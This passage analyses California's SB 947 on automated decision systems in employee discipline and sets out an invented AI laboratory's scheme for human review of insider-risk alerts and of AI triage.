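The reviewer may check the decision against the data that the system collected or used, or against other relevant information. The act's examples of other information are managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. The act joins the two sources with "or", so checking against either is enough.

Some accounts of the law misstate what it requires of reviewers. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must provide their own evidence. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers before Newsom signed the bill, says someone will need to review evaluations, files and interviews, but the act lists these only as things a reviewer may use. An article in the National Law Review quotes the rule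 correctly but then makes the opposite mistake, summarizing it as a duty to use the same information as the system.

TechRadar's description would have been nearly right in June 2026. Under the version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer had to conduct an independent investigation. That requirement survived until August 21, when the Assembly amended the bill nine days before passing it, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Several other protections changed at the same time:

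| | June 2026 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Independent investigation that compiles supporting information | Corroboration with the system's own data or other information |
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Predictions of behaviour | Not allowed as a basis for employment decisions | Not allowed as a way to punish workers for exercising legal rights |
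| Data on request | A copy of the past 12 months' data, with the output and supporting evidence | A description of the data |

Checking the underlying data is still useful, because the reviewer might find in the log that a backup program had inflated the engineer's download count. But if her manager had told her to copy the project, the reviewer could confirm that all 4,000 downloads took place and never learn that she had permission. An independent investigation would probably have included talking to the manager.

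The engineer could argue that the enacted version also requires more than a second look at the log, because the reviewer must corroborate "the decision" and a list of downloads does not support dismissing her for theft. This argument is reasonable, but her employer could avoid it by accusing her only of exceeding a download limit, which the log would prove.

The engineer could also argue that the output was incomplete because it left out her manager's instructions. An employer may not use output that the reviewer considers incomplete, but the act doesn't require the reviewer to look for what is missing. It also sets no standard for the reviewer's training, authority or independence, whereas European regulators expect a reviewer to have the competence and authority to change the decision. Apparently, the investigator who built the case against the engineer could also be the person who corroborates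 the output.

### When reliance becomes "primary"

The act does not define "primarily relies", even though most of an employer's duties depend on that phrase. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Elastic, complained about this in a letter to the bill's author five weeks before Newsom signed it. The National Law Review article predicts that the phrase's meaning will end up being disputed in court.

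Suppose the engineer's employer gave 40% of the weight to her risk score and 30% each to an earlier warning and a complaint from her manager. The score was the most important single factor, but it counted for less than the other two combined, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

A court could also ask whether the employer would have dismissed her without the software. If nobody would have looked at her downloads without the alert, then under this test the employer would have relied primarily on the software, even after a long investigation. The same would be true in almost every case that begins with an alert. That seems too broad, because an alert can start a case without being the reason for its outcome.

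Managers rarely assign a percentage to how much they relied on software, so the employer's records will matter. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated decision system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives the employer a reason to keep records, and the safest course is to corroborate the system's output whenever software played a substantial part.

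However, someone first has to show that the employer used the system, and the engineer may never learn that it did. An employer that believes it did not rely primarily on the software has no duty to tell her about it. A more thorough investigation can therefore leave her knowing less. If the investigator interviewed witnesses and relied mainly on what they said, the employer would not have to mention the score that started the case. The Amsterdam appeal ruling left a similar gap because it tied the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions.

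### Which security tools the act covers

To count as an automated decision system, software has to meet all of these conditions:

- It derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence.
- It issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation.
- Someone uses it to assist or replace human discretionary decisions.
- It "materially impacts natural persons", a phrase the act leaves undefined.

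The act excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, and identity and access management tools, which check who someone is and control what their account can open. It also excludes calculators, as well as databases and other compilations of data.

The list makes sense for routine protection. A firewall may block thousands of connections an hour, and a manager could not usefully corroborate each one. But the Legislature took the whole definition from an earlier law that requires California to keep an inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies, so it did not write the list with misconduct cases in mind.

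The act excludes types of product rather than particular uses, which makes the exclusions hard to apply to modern security software. The list does not include insider-risk or data-loss software, so those products have no automatic exemption. A company may also buy a tool with one component that scores employees and another that restricts their access. The act does not specify how to treat such a combination, or what happens when an employer dismisses someone mainly because of an excluded tool's output.

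A raw access log is a compilation of data, so it falls outside the definition. If an analyst reads the log without software that ranks or interprets it and concludes that the engineer stole files, the act does not apply, even if the analyst misread the log. Horizon calculated shortfalls by simple subtraction, so the act might not have covered it either.

The act also exempts software that an employer needs to comply with a federal law or contract on developing certain aircraft, or products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. A defence contractor could probably use this exemption for monitoring that the government requires, but not for monitoring unrelated staff. A union contract can waive the act if it does so explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. The contractors in Anthropic's demonstration of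 CLUE would have no rights under the act if they were genuinely independent rather than employees.

### Five security outputs

No court has interpreted the act yet, so the table below applies its wording to five common outputs and marks the doubtful answers.

| Output | Is the system covered? | Must a person corroborate it? |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter blocks an email | No | No |
| Software locks an account | **Uncertain** | Probably not, unless the lock amounts to discipline (**uncertain**) |
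| Data-loss software raises an alert | Probably, but **uncertain** for simple rules | Only if the employer relies primarily on it to discipline or dismiss |
| Insider-risk software scores an employee | Very probably | Only if the employer relies primarily on it to discipline or dismiss |
| An AI-written summary recommends dismissal | Almost certainly | Yes, if the employer mainly follows it |

**The blocked email** is the easiest case if a spam filter blocked it, because the Act excludes spam filters. That exclusion probably would not apply if data-loss software stopped the engineer from sending a confidential file to her private address. But blocking a message is not discipline, so nobody would need to corroborate the block unless the employer later used it against her.

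Account locks are much harder to classify. An access management tool that locks an account after ten wrong passwords is clearly outside the act. But insider-risk software might calculate a score for an engineer and trigger the access tool to lock her out. Her employer would argue that the act doesn't apply because an excluded tool carried out the lock, and she would respond that the insider-risk software made the decision. Her argument seems better, because otherwise an employer could avoid the act by sending every automated decision through an excluded tool.

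For the Act to apply, a lockout also has to be disciplinary. A paid afternoon without access is probably containment, while three weeks of unpaid suspension looks much more like punishment. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes a software developer in California whose employer's system dismissed him because of a data error. The system cut off his access to the office and his workstation without human intervention, and he missed three weeks of work without pay before the company fixed the problem. The bill's author used this case to show why California needed the law, yet an employer in a similar case could now argue that its access management tool was exempt, although the better argument is that dismissing someone goes beyond managing access.

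In August, the Legislature removed "deactivation" from the rule on relying solely on software, but the word still appears in the section on the employer's burden of proof. This looks like an oversight, though lawyers may argue about it.

**The data-loss alert** probably fits the definition if the software learns an employee's normal behaviour and flags unusual downloads. It may not if a fixed rule flags anyone who downloads more than 500 files, depending on how broadly a court reads "data analytics". The alert must also have a material effect on someone. Most alerts have none because an analyst closes them, but an alert that leads to an employee's dismissal does.

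The insider-risk score fits the definition well, since the definition lists scores as an example. An employer might still argue that the score only determined which alerts an analyst read first. That argument would be good only if the investigator later reached an independent conclusion rather than repeating the score.

The June version would have restricted these scores more tightly by barring employers from using predictions of a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions for employment decisions. That rule would have covered a score that estimated whether the engineer was likely to steal data, but it might not have covered software that only counted her past downloads. After the August amendments, an employer can use such a prediction if someone corroborates it. The employer still may not use the software to predict who will exercise a legal right, such as joining a union, and act against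 them for it.

A separate law, AB 1883, will limit some insider-risk monitoring from January 1, 2027. According to a second article in the National Law Review, it prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer an individual's emotional state, with a safety exception that is still unclear. The security association INSA recommends looking for disengagement in the tone of employees' messages, a practice the law could restrict.

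**The AI-written summary** is the clearest case because it makes a recommendation about someone's job. A sentence recommending dismissal is surely a "simplified output", even if an employer might object that a ten-page report is not. If the employer deleted that sentence but the summary still presented the engineer as guilty, it would be less certain that the summary was a "simplified output", though its effect on a manager might be the same.

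### What the employee learns

An employer that relied primarily on software must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her about the decision. The notice must be in plain language and state that:

- the employer relied primarily on an automated decision system;
- a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
- a named contact can give her more information, including about her right to a description of her data; and
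- the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights.

The engineer receives the notice with the decision, so she has no chance to mention her manager's instructions before losing her job. The notice also does not have to explain what the reviewer checked, so an employer could use the same sentence about corroboration in every dismissal letter.

She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used. Her employer might reply that the system used her downloads and her resignation. It is unclear whether the employer would also have to tell her the number of downloads, though a description without it would hardly be meaningful. Even with the number, she could not tell from the description that a backup program had copied the same files repeatedly. The June version would have required a copy of her data, which could have shown her this.

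The act does not require employers to keep the data. California's civil rights regulations partly fill this gap by requiring employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, according to the Business Software Alliance. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for system logs. California's longer period gives a dismissed employee a better chance of obtaining the evidence.

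### Penalties and enforcement

The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate violations, issue citations, order temporary relief and go to court. Public prosecutors, including the attorney general, can also sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed the engineer without corroboration or notice might owe $1,000 for two violations, which would hardly deter a large company.

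The state could have difficulty investigating even a small share of complaints. CalMatters cites an estimate from the commissioner's office that the bill might lead to as many as 4,000 complaints a year. The office put its costs at about $5.1 million a year if it investigated 285 more cases, which is roughly one complaint in 14 and nearly $18,000 per investigation. The estimate predates the August amendments, which removed independent contractors and made enforcement by the commissioner optional, so the final numbers could be lower.

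Courts can impose more serious consequences than the $500 penalty. The commissioner or a prosecutor can sue for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. CDF Labor Law expects that the commissioner will also be able to order reinstatement. The act does not mention reinstatement, but it lets the commissioner use procedures from existing labour law.

An early June version of the bill would have let workers sue for damages, but the Legislature removed that right later in the month. Senator Jerry McNerney's office confirms in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that the bill creates no private right of action. According to the first National Law Review article, employees may still try to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them enforce parts of the Labor Code for themselves and their colleagues. Courts have not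 yet decided whether that would work.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 7

McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, reached Newsom in 2025. It would have required employers to give workers advance notice of automated decision systems and keep an updated list of every system in use (California Legislature, *SB 7*, 2025). It covered many more decisions than discipline and dismissal.

Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. HR Dive reported that he shared McNerney's concern about unregulated software but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to the bill's ban on using customer ratings as a system's main source of data, arguing that ratings can help employers reward good employees. He wanted to see how well new rules from the state's privacy agency worked before adding another law.

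SB 947 met the first two objections by dropping the advance notice and the restriction on customer ratings, but it did not meet the third. Newsom signed it three months before January 1, 2027, when businesses have to start complying with the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, so nobody could yet have assessed how well those rules worked.

### What unions and business groups argued

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that employers already let software make decisions about people's livelihoods. It cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a commercial careers site, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises, layoffs and dismissals. Of those, 20%, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let AI make final decisions without human input. The survey is weak evidence about the size of the problem because it does not show how many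 of these decisions were dismissals or how many were wrong.

McNerney's example of the locked-out developer is better evidence that serious mistakes happen. The unions and their allies also argued that the June version would stop employers from disciplining workers for "actions they have not committed". That was a strong argument for restricting predictive scores, but the restriction did not become law.

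A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned of higher costs, expensive lawsuits for even the smallest employers, and less investment in tools that could reduce bias. It accepted that employers might unfairly dismiss people based solely on software, but argued that the bill was not tailored to those cases. This criticism was stronger against the June version of the bill. By the end of August, the bill no longer gave workers the right to sue and its main duties applied only to discipline and dismissal, yet legislative analysts still quoted the coalition's objections in almost the same words.

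Local governments objected that union contracts already let many public employees appeal personnel decisions, and that a second process could cause confusion. The act's waiver for union contracts partly addresses this, but only where both sides agree to it.

The Business Software Alliance made the most specific criticism, which is that a dismissal could fall under SB 947, the privacy agency's rules and the civil rights regulations, each with different definitions. The alliance also points out that the privacy agency considered covering software that was a "key factor" in a human decision, then chose to regulate only decisions made without human involvement. The alliance argues that SB 947 reverses that choice before anyone has tested it. The alliance's members sell the software in question, but the rules do overlap, and working out how will be costly for employers.

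The overlap with the privacy agency's rules may also help employees. Under those rules, a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer doesn't meet these conditions, the employer must generally tell the employee about the system beforehand and let her either opt out or appeal to a person who will consider her evidence. SB 947 leaves these rules in force for businesses subject to California's consumer privacy law. An employer that only had someone recheck the engineer's download log might satisfy SB 947 and still have to offer her an appeal under the privacy rules.

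## A worked division of decisions for one company

The European and Californian rules leave most of the review for employers to organize. The design below is for an invented AI laboratory with 10,000 employees, the same size as the company in the base-rate example. It is original to this reference, and no regulator has endorsed it and no company has tested it. Another employer could reasonably choose different deadlines and thresholds.

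Published guidance supports several of the steps. The most detailed is the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which has collected more than 3,000 insider incident cases. The guide advises companies to set a timeline for every action and define precisely who decides how an incident is resolved. It predates the common use of language models in triage. CISA's guide is newer, but SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that it is not a framework for governing AI agents. Employers therefore have good advice on whom to involve, but little on which decisions software may make.

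The design covers data and computer systems but not violence, because a threat of violence needs a faster process and different experts. CISA's guide also deals with violence, as Infosecurity Magazine notes.

### Eight decisions

| Decision | Effect on a person | Can the company undo it? | Cost of delay | Automation allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a duplicate alert | None | Yes, while the logs last | Small per alert, large in bulk | Acts alone | Software, under a rule an engineer approved |
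| Close a technical alert as a false positive | None | Yes, while the logs last | Real attacks wait in the queue | Acts alone | Software; analysts check a random sample |
| Close an alert that points at an employee | Ends the suspicion | Yes, while the logs last | She stays under suspicion | Acts unless stopped if a record shows permission; otherwise advises | Software or an analyst; an analyst looks at every closure |
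| Block one file transfer | A short interruption | Yes, in minutes | The file may be gone | Acts alone | Software; an analyst can release the file |
| Lock access in an emergency | Lost working time, possible embarrassment | The lock, but not the embarrassment | Possibly severe and permanent | Acts unless stopped | Software or the on-call analyst, who reviews every lock |
| Investigate a named employee | Colleagues read her data and suspect her | Only partly | Usually modest if a lock is in place | Advises | Head of insider risk, if a lawyer agrees |
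| Record a finding | Lasting damage to her career | On paper | Usually small | Gathers evidence only | A reviewer outside security |
| Dismiss her | Loss of her livelihood | Partly, after months | Usually small | None | A senior manager, with HR and legal advice |

Most of the divisions in the table depend on whether the company can undo a mistake and how much harm waiting would do. Clinton similarly recommends human review of any destructive or irreversible decision by AI agents that read information from untrusted sources. An accusation is nearly irreversible. Gardner and colleagues warn that an allegation "can never be fully retracted", because the people who heard it will remember it even after the company clears the employee.

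Software may close an alert about an employee only if a record shows that she had permission for the activity. Someone else must have written that record before the activity began, because otherwise a thief could clear herself by writing one.

The emergency lock is the most debatable entry. Scanner's *Building Your First AI SOC Agents* (2026), from a company that sells log-search software, advises against letting agents disable accounts at first and questions whether they ever should. Whitelaw (2026), who works for Exabeam, another security vendor, argues in *Where Should Humans Sit in AI-Driven Cybersecurity?* that requiring approval for every decision causes delays where speed is often critical. The laboratory allows the lock because some of its losses would be permanent, but only under the rule set out below.

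### What moves an alert across the line

The company draws the line between locking access and investigating a named employee. Once an alert crosses that line, software may still fetch records and may close the alert in the employee's favour, as with US security clearances. Any step against the employee, except an emergency lock, needs a named person's approval. Any one of four conditions moves an alert across the line.

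An alert has a **named suspect** once somebody, or some program, starts asking whether the account's owner did something wrong. An account name alone is not enough, because almost every alert contains one. Ten failed logins on the engineer's account only raise a question about her password, but the 4,000 downloads from her usual laptop soon lead to asking whether she did something wrong. A search that begins with a list of names, such as Anthropic's check on three contractors, has named suspects from the start.

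The triage system is allowed to report that an account renamed 40 files before copying them, but not to infer that the engineer meant to hide them. The laboratory therefore removes "malicious" from the labels the system can give employee alerts, leaving only "duplicate", "explained by a record" and "needs a person".

A referral to human resources tells more people that the company suspects her, and the company cannot undo that. Software may look up her last working day in the HR system without human review, because nobody in HR learns the reason for the lookup.

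The laboratory deletes each risk score when it closes the alert, so that one mistake does not make the next alert look worse. It also rejects the SEI's suggestion that HR could draw up a watch list of personnel for the security team, because a watch list is a lasting risk score with only two values, listed or not listed. The SEI's advice to examine activity for 30 days before and after a resignation is easier to accept, provided the laboratory treats everyone with the same access alike and stops the extra monitoring when that period ends.

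Deleting old suspicion scores could help a patient thief who takes 50 files a month. But the laboratory keeps its download logs, so a detection rule can still add up three months of downloads.

### The rule for emergency containment

An AI laboratory's most valuable files include its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Nobody can reliably recover every copy of stolen weights. Security Today reports that CISA's guide also warns of insiders with privileged access who could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Software may therefore act before a person does, under these conditions:

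1. The activity is still under way and could cause harm that the laboratory could not reverse. A resignation, a past download or a high score is not enough.
2. The software restricts as little as will stop the harm. It blocks one transfer before it closes off a data store, and closes off a data store before it locks the account. Email, payroll and HR systems stay open to the employee unless an intruder may be using her account.
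3. The on-call analyst reviews the restriction within an hour and records why it should stay or go.
4. The restriction lapses after four hours unless a named person renews it. Each renewal lasts at most one working day, and a fourth needs the agreement of a senior manager outside security. The employee keeps her full pay.
5. The employee receives the same neutral message as everyone else, and her manager hears only that she has a temporary access problem.
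6. The restriction is never evidence of guilt. It does not raise a score or count as an earlier incident.

The last condition matters because a 2% probability of theft was enough to justify locking an employee out in the earlier example. An employee locked out at that probability is 98% likely to be innocent.

A message to the employee could read: "We have paused your access to the code store because of unusual activity. Common causes include ordinary work, a software fault and a stolen password. Please call the security desk." The analyst should also phone her, using a number from personnel records in case an intruder has changed the one in her account profile.

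If an AI agent was acting under the employee's identity, the analyst should stop the agent first. Clinton describes similar levels of control for Claude Cowork, where administrators can disable write access for a single connection, remove one group's access, or switch off all connections.

The four-hour limit creates a risk, because an intruder could keep the analysts busy until a lock lapsed. For the model weights alone, the restriction therefore stays until a person decides, and the system calls a more senior person every hour. An employee who cannot open one data store overnight loses very little. Elsewhere, it is better to let a lock expire than to risk leaving it in place because someone forgot about it. Microsoft warns that false positives nobody triages lead to unnecessary restrictions on legitimate users.

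The laboratory can have software close every leaver's account at the end of their last day, which accuses nobody because it applies to all leavers. This can prevent incidents like one that Gardner and colleagues describe, in which a support technician logged in three months after leaving his company, changed the administrators' passwords and shut down nearly all its servers. HR had not told the security team that he had left.

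Suppose the engineer works at this laboratory. On Tuesday evening, the software finds no written permission for her downloads, which are still running and include unreleased training code. It blocks her access to the code store but leaves her other access unchanged. The analyst phones her 30 minutes later, and she says that her manager asked her to copy the project for her successor. The analyst keeps the restriction overnight, asks the manager in the morning what handover work he assigned, and gets the same answer. The analyst then restores her access and closes the alert as permitted, without telling HR. If the manager had denied asking her, the head of insider risk would have had to decide whether to open an investigation.

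### The reviewer's file

The head of insider risk cannot open an investigation until a lawyer has checked whether it concerns a protected disclosure. If the investigator then believes that the engineer broke a policy, he prepares a file for the reviewer, who decides whether to record a finding. The file contains:

- the exact policy and the act that supposedly broke it
- the individual log entries behind every total
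- evidence from outside the system that raised the alert, such as the manager's account or the files themselves
- the detection rule, the model version and the prompt, with their known faults and past false alerts
- the innocent explanations that the investigator tested, and how
- what the investigator could not find out
- the engineer's reply in her own words

The file leaves out her risk score, dismissed alerts and emergency lock. It leaves out her performance reviews too, unless the accusation is about her performance. None of these shows whether she had permission to copy the files.

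The reviewer reads the evidence and records a provisional view before opening the AI's summary. The experiments on review methods gave this order only mixed support, but it adds little work and leaves a record of whether the summary changed her mind. The summary must end with open questions instead of a recommendation. Scanner suggests asking "Is this user authorized to access this system?" instead of telling the analyst to disable the account. Its customers' security teams reported that analysts sometimes follow such instructions without thinking, though this is their impression and not a measured result. A question also leaves the decision with the reviewer.

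A reviewer might satisfy California's duty of corroboration by only comparing the alert with its own log. This file also requires evidence from outside that log and the employee's reply.

### Separate people, a reply and an appeal

The investigator gathers evidence, a separate reviewer makes the finding, and a senior manager decides on the sanction. CISA's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separation* (2024) likewise tells security staff to work with HR, management and lawyers when someone leaves involuntarily. The reviewer reports to neither the head of security nor the engineer's manager, and the laboratory may not discipline a reviewer for clearing someone.

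Dividing these decisions also protects the company from its own investigators. Gardner and colleagues warn that people could use an insider-risk programme to accuse someone falsely or hide their own theft. An alert about a member of the insider-risk team therefore goes to the legal department, which brings in an outside investigator.

CISA recommends a governance group with members from physical security, HR, IT, legal and privacy, according to Security Today. At the laboratory, this group approves the rules and reads monthly totals. It does not discuss individual cases because each extra member, despite bringing useful knowledge, would be one more person who knew about the accusation. The laboratory's threat management team also takes no part in findings, because CISA's *Managing Insider Threats* describes that team's job as prevention.

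The SEI advises companies to hide an inquiry from the suspect. Secrecy is sensible early on, because a thief who knows about the inquiry could destroy evidence. But an employee who never learns of the accusation cannot answer it. The laboratory allows ten working days of secrecy for the investigator to copy the evidence. It then shows the engineer the file, with other people's private data removed, and gives her five working days to reply in writing or in person, with a colleague or adviser present if she wishes.

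The engineer has nine working days left, so she might leave before the process ends. She keeps her right to reply and appeal even if she does, because a finding could still affect her references or lead to a lawsuit.

She has ten working days to appeal to a senior manager from another division who took no part in the case. He can consider new evidence, question the reviewer and order the security team to produce more logs. A dismissal takes effect only when the deadline passes without an appeal or the appeal fails. Until then, she is on paid leave without access to sensitive systems. If she wins, the laboratory corrects its records and writes to everyone who knew about the accusation, so the investigator must keep a list of their names.

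The final record shows who made each decision, when, what they opened, and their reasons in their own words. It also includes the AI's output, so that an auditor can see how often the reviewer agreed with it. The legal department keeps the record for at least four years, in line with California's rule for data from automated decision systems, and for longer if a claim is pending. The triage system cannot read the record, so a case in which an employee was cleared does not count against her in a later one.

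### How many reviewers the laboratory needs

A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month. If a case takes six hours, including the meeting with the employee and the written reasons, then:

reviewers = cases a month × 6 / 160

| Situation | Cases a month | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After AI triage | 27 | 162 | 1.0 |
| After AI triage, with twice as many false flags from the detector | 37 | 222 | 1.4 |
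| Without AI triage | 118 | 708 | 4.4 |

The first result doesn't account for reviewers' holidays, illness and training. If each reviewer has 130 usable hours a month, the laboratory would need 1.2 reviewers after AI triage and 5.4 without it. It should hire two, partly because a single reviewer would eventually receive a case about a friend. The investigator will clear some of the 27 cases before they reach a reviewer, which leaves time for the difficult ones.

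AI triage makes careful review practical here. Without it, the laboratory would need four or five reviewers, or a single reviewer would have about 80 minutes for each case (160 hours divided by 118 cases). But this reduction in work depends on the 91 alerts that the triage system removed, so someone has to check those as well.

### Checking what the software closes

Each quarter, analysts check a random sample of 300 technical alerts that the software closed. They see these mixed in with open alerts and without the software's answer. If a share *p* of all closures were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1%:

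0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the laboratory checks 300 closures and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of closures are wrong. At 15 minutes a check, this takes 75 hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no errors, or 750 hours.

The calculation assumes that analysts recognize every error they see. If they notice only 60%, a clean sample shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. If the software closes 3,000 alerts a day, even a 1% error rate would mean 30 wrong closures a day.

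A system can also have a low error rate among the alerts it closes and still miss every thief. Scanner gave a language model 348 known false alarms and one insider threat that the company had invented. Working alone, the model called 247 of the false alarms benign, 50 suspicious and 51 malicious. It also called the insider benign, missing the only threat. That was one error in 248 benign verdicts, or 0.4%. A sample of 300 closures from a system with that error rate would have about a 30% chance of containing no errors.

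Scanner reports that adding a method for testing competing explanations raised the model's accuracy from 71% to 78% and eliminated its false "malicious" verdicts. The improved system identified the insider after an analyst told it to investigate further. The test included only one planted threat, so it cannot show how often the system would miss others.

The laboratory therefore also plants 30 simulated thefts on invented accounts. If the software passes all of them to a person, its miss rate for thefts of that kind is probably below 10% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Real thieves may behave differently from the simulations, so this is a minimum test.

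Alerts about employees need closer checking. In the base-rate example, triage removes about 91 of these alerts a month, including about one that involves a real rule-breaker. At that error rate of roughly 1%, a sample of 300 removed alerts would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors. An analyst therefore looks at all 91 instead of a sample, which takes about 23 hours a month at 15 minutes each. A full six-hour review of each would take 546 hours.

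### When to widen or withdraw autonomy

| What happens | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| A clean sample of 300, with every planted theft caught | Lets software close one more type of technical alert, in one team first |
| A new model, prompt, tool or data source | Returns the system to giving advice until it passes the tests again |
| Software wrongly closes a serious alert | Stops automatic closing for that detection rule the same day |
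| Analysts review locks late twice in a month | Stops automatic locks except on the model weights until it has enough staff |
| Reviewers uphold nearly every accusation | Plants errors in old, anonymized files to see whether reviewers notice them |
| Several employees report the same fault | Suspends the detection rule and reopens findings that relied on it |

Even if tests show that the software rarely makes mistakes on a certain type of alert, the company never lets it make findings against employees or dismiss them. The engineer still needs a person who will hear her explanation and take responsibility for the decision.

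Clinton says Anthropic expands access in a similar way, enabling an agent for a small group and watching what it does before extending it to others. A person with the authority to accept the risk should approve each extension.

A change of model gets its own entry because earlier test results may no longer apply. Anthropic's incident-response agent began asking another agent for help after an upgrade that changed only its model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a risk management framework for information systems in general. Under that framework, as Gardner and colleagues summarize it, organizations should document changes to a system, analyse how those changes affect security, and keep checking whether their controls work. The laboratory applies the same steps to its triage system, and its contract with any AI supplier must require notice before the model changes.

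Before switching models, the laboratory runs the old and new ones on the same alerts. If they disagree on 5% of 3,000 alerts, analysts have 150 to examine. This comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both models make, so the new model also has to pass the random checks and catch the planted thefts.

If the laboratory withdrew all of the language model's autonomy at once, thousands of alerts would go back to people who could not read them. The laboratory should therefore close exact duplicates with an ordinary database query, which keeps working while the model can only advise. It can withdraw the remaining permissions one detection rule at a time, starting with the rules that could hide the most serious harm.

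### Delay, cost and private data

Whitelaw's objection to delay is strong for alerts and locks, where the design lets software act first, but much weaker for findings. Once a lock has stopped the downloads, taking two weeks to decide whether the engineer broke a policy rarely lets more data escape. Faster detection, rather than a faster accusation, would have helped in one of the SEI's cases. A chemist opened more than 15,000 documents and 20,000 abstracts over the four months before he left. He had downloaded 15 times as much as the next-highest user, but his employer noticed only after he resigned.

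Delay also hurts innocent employees, who may spend weeks under suspicion. The laboratory therefore requires a finding within 30 working days of the start of an investigation. If it misses the deadline, a senior manager outside security must close the case or explain the extension to the employee in writing.

Two reviewers would be a modest expense for a company of this size. If each costs $200,000 a year including overheads, together they cost $400,000, or about $1,230 for each of 324 annual cases. Security Today reports that CISA cites research putting the average annual cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million, and $400,000 is about 2% of that. The comparison shows only that the reviewers are affordable, because they prevent wrongful findings and most of the $17.4 million comes from other kinds of harm. Investigators, analysts and paid leave would cost extra. A company with 200 employees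 could not copy the whole design, but it could pay an outside reviewer by the case.

The objection about privacy is harder to answer. A proper review requires another person to read the engineer's files and perhaps her messages, some of which will be from colleagues whom nobody suspects. The SEI suggests concealing who is under investigation by requesting logs for the whole department, but this exposes more people's data to protect the suspect's reputation.

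The laboratory can reduce that exposure by having a records officer outside the investigation make such requests and pass on only the relevant entries. The reviewer sees what the investigator relied on and what the employee asks her to consider, after a lawyer has removed communications with doctors and legal advisers. She cannot search the company's systems herself. The system logs every file she opens, and the privacy team checks those logs.

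Because of these limits, the company could miss evidence that would clear the engineer, such as a message from her manager in a channel nobody searched. She can therefore name places to look, and the records officer must search them and report the result to her and the reviewer. She may have to let the company read more of her messages to prove that she did nothing wrong.
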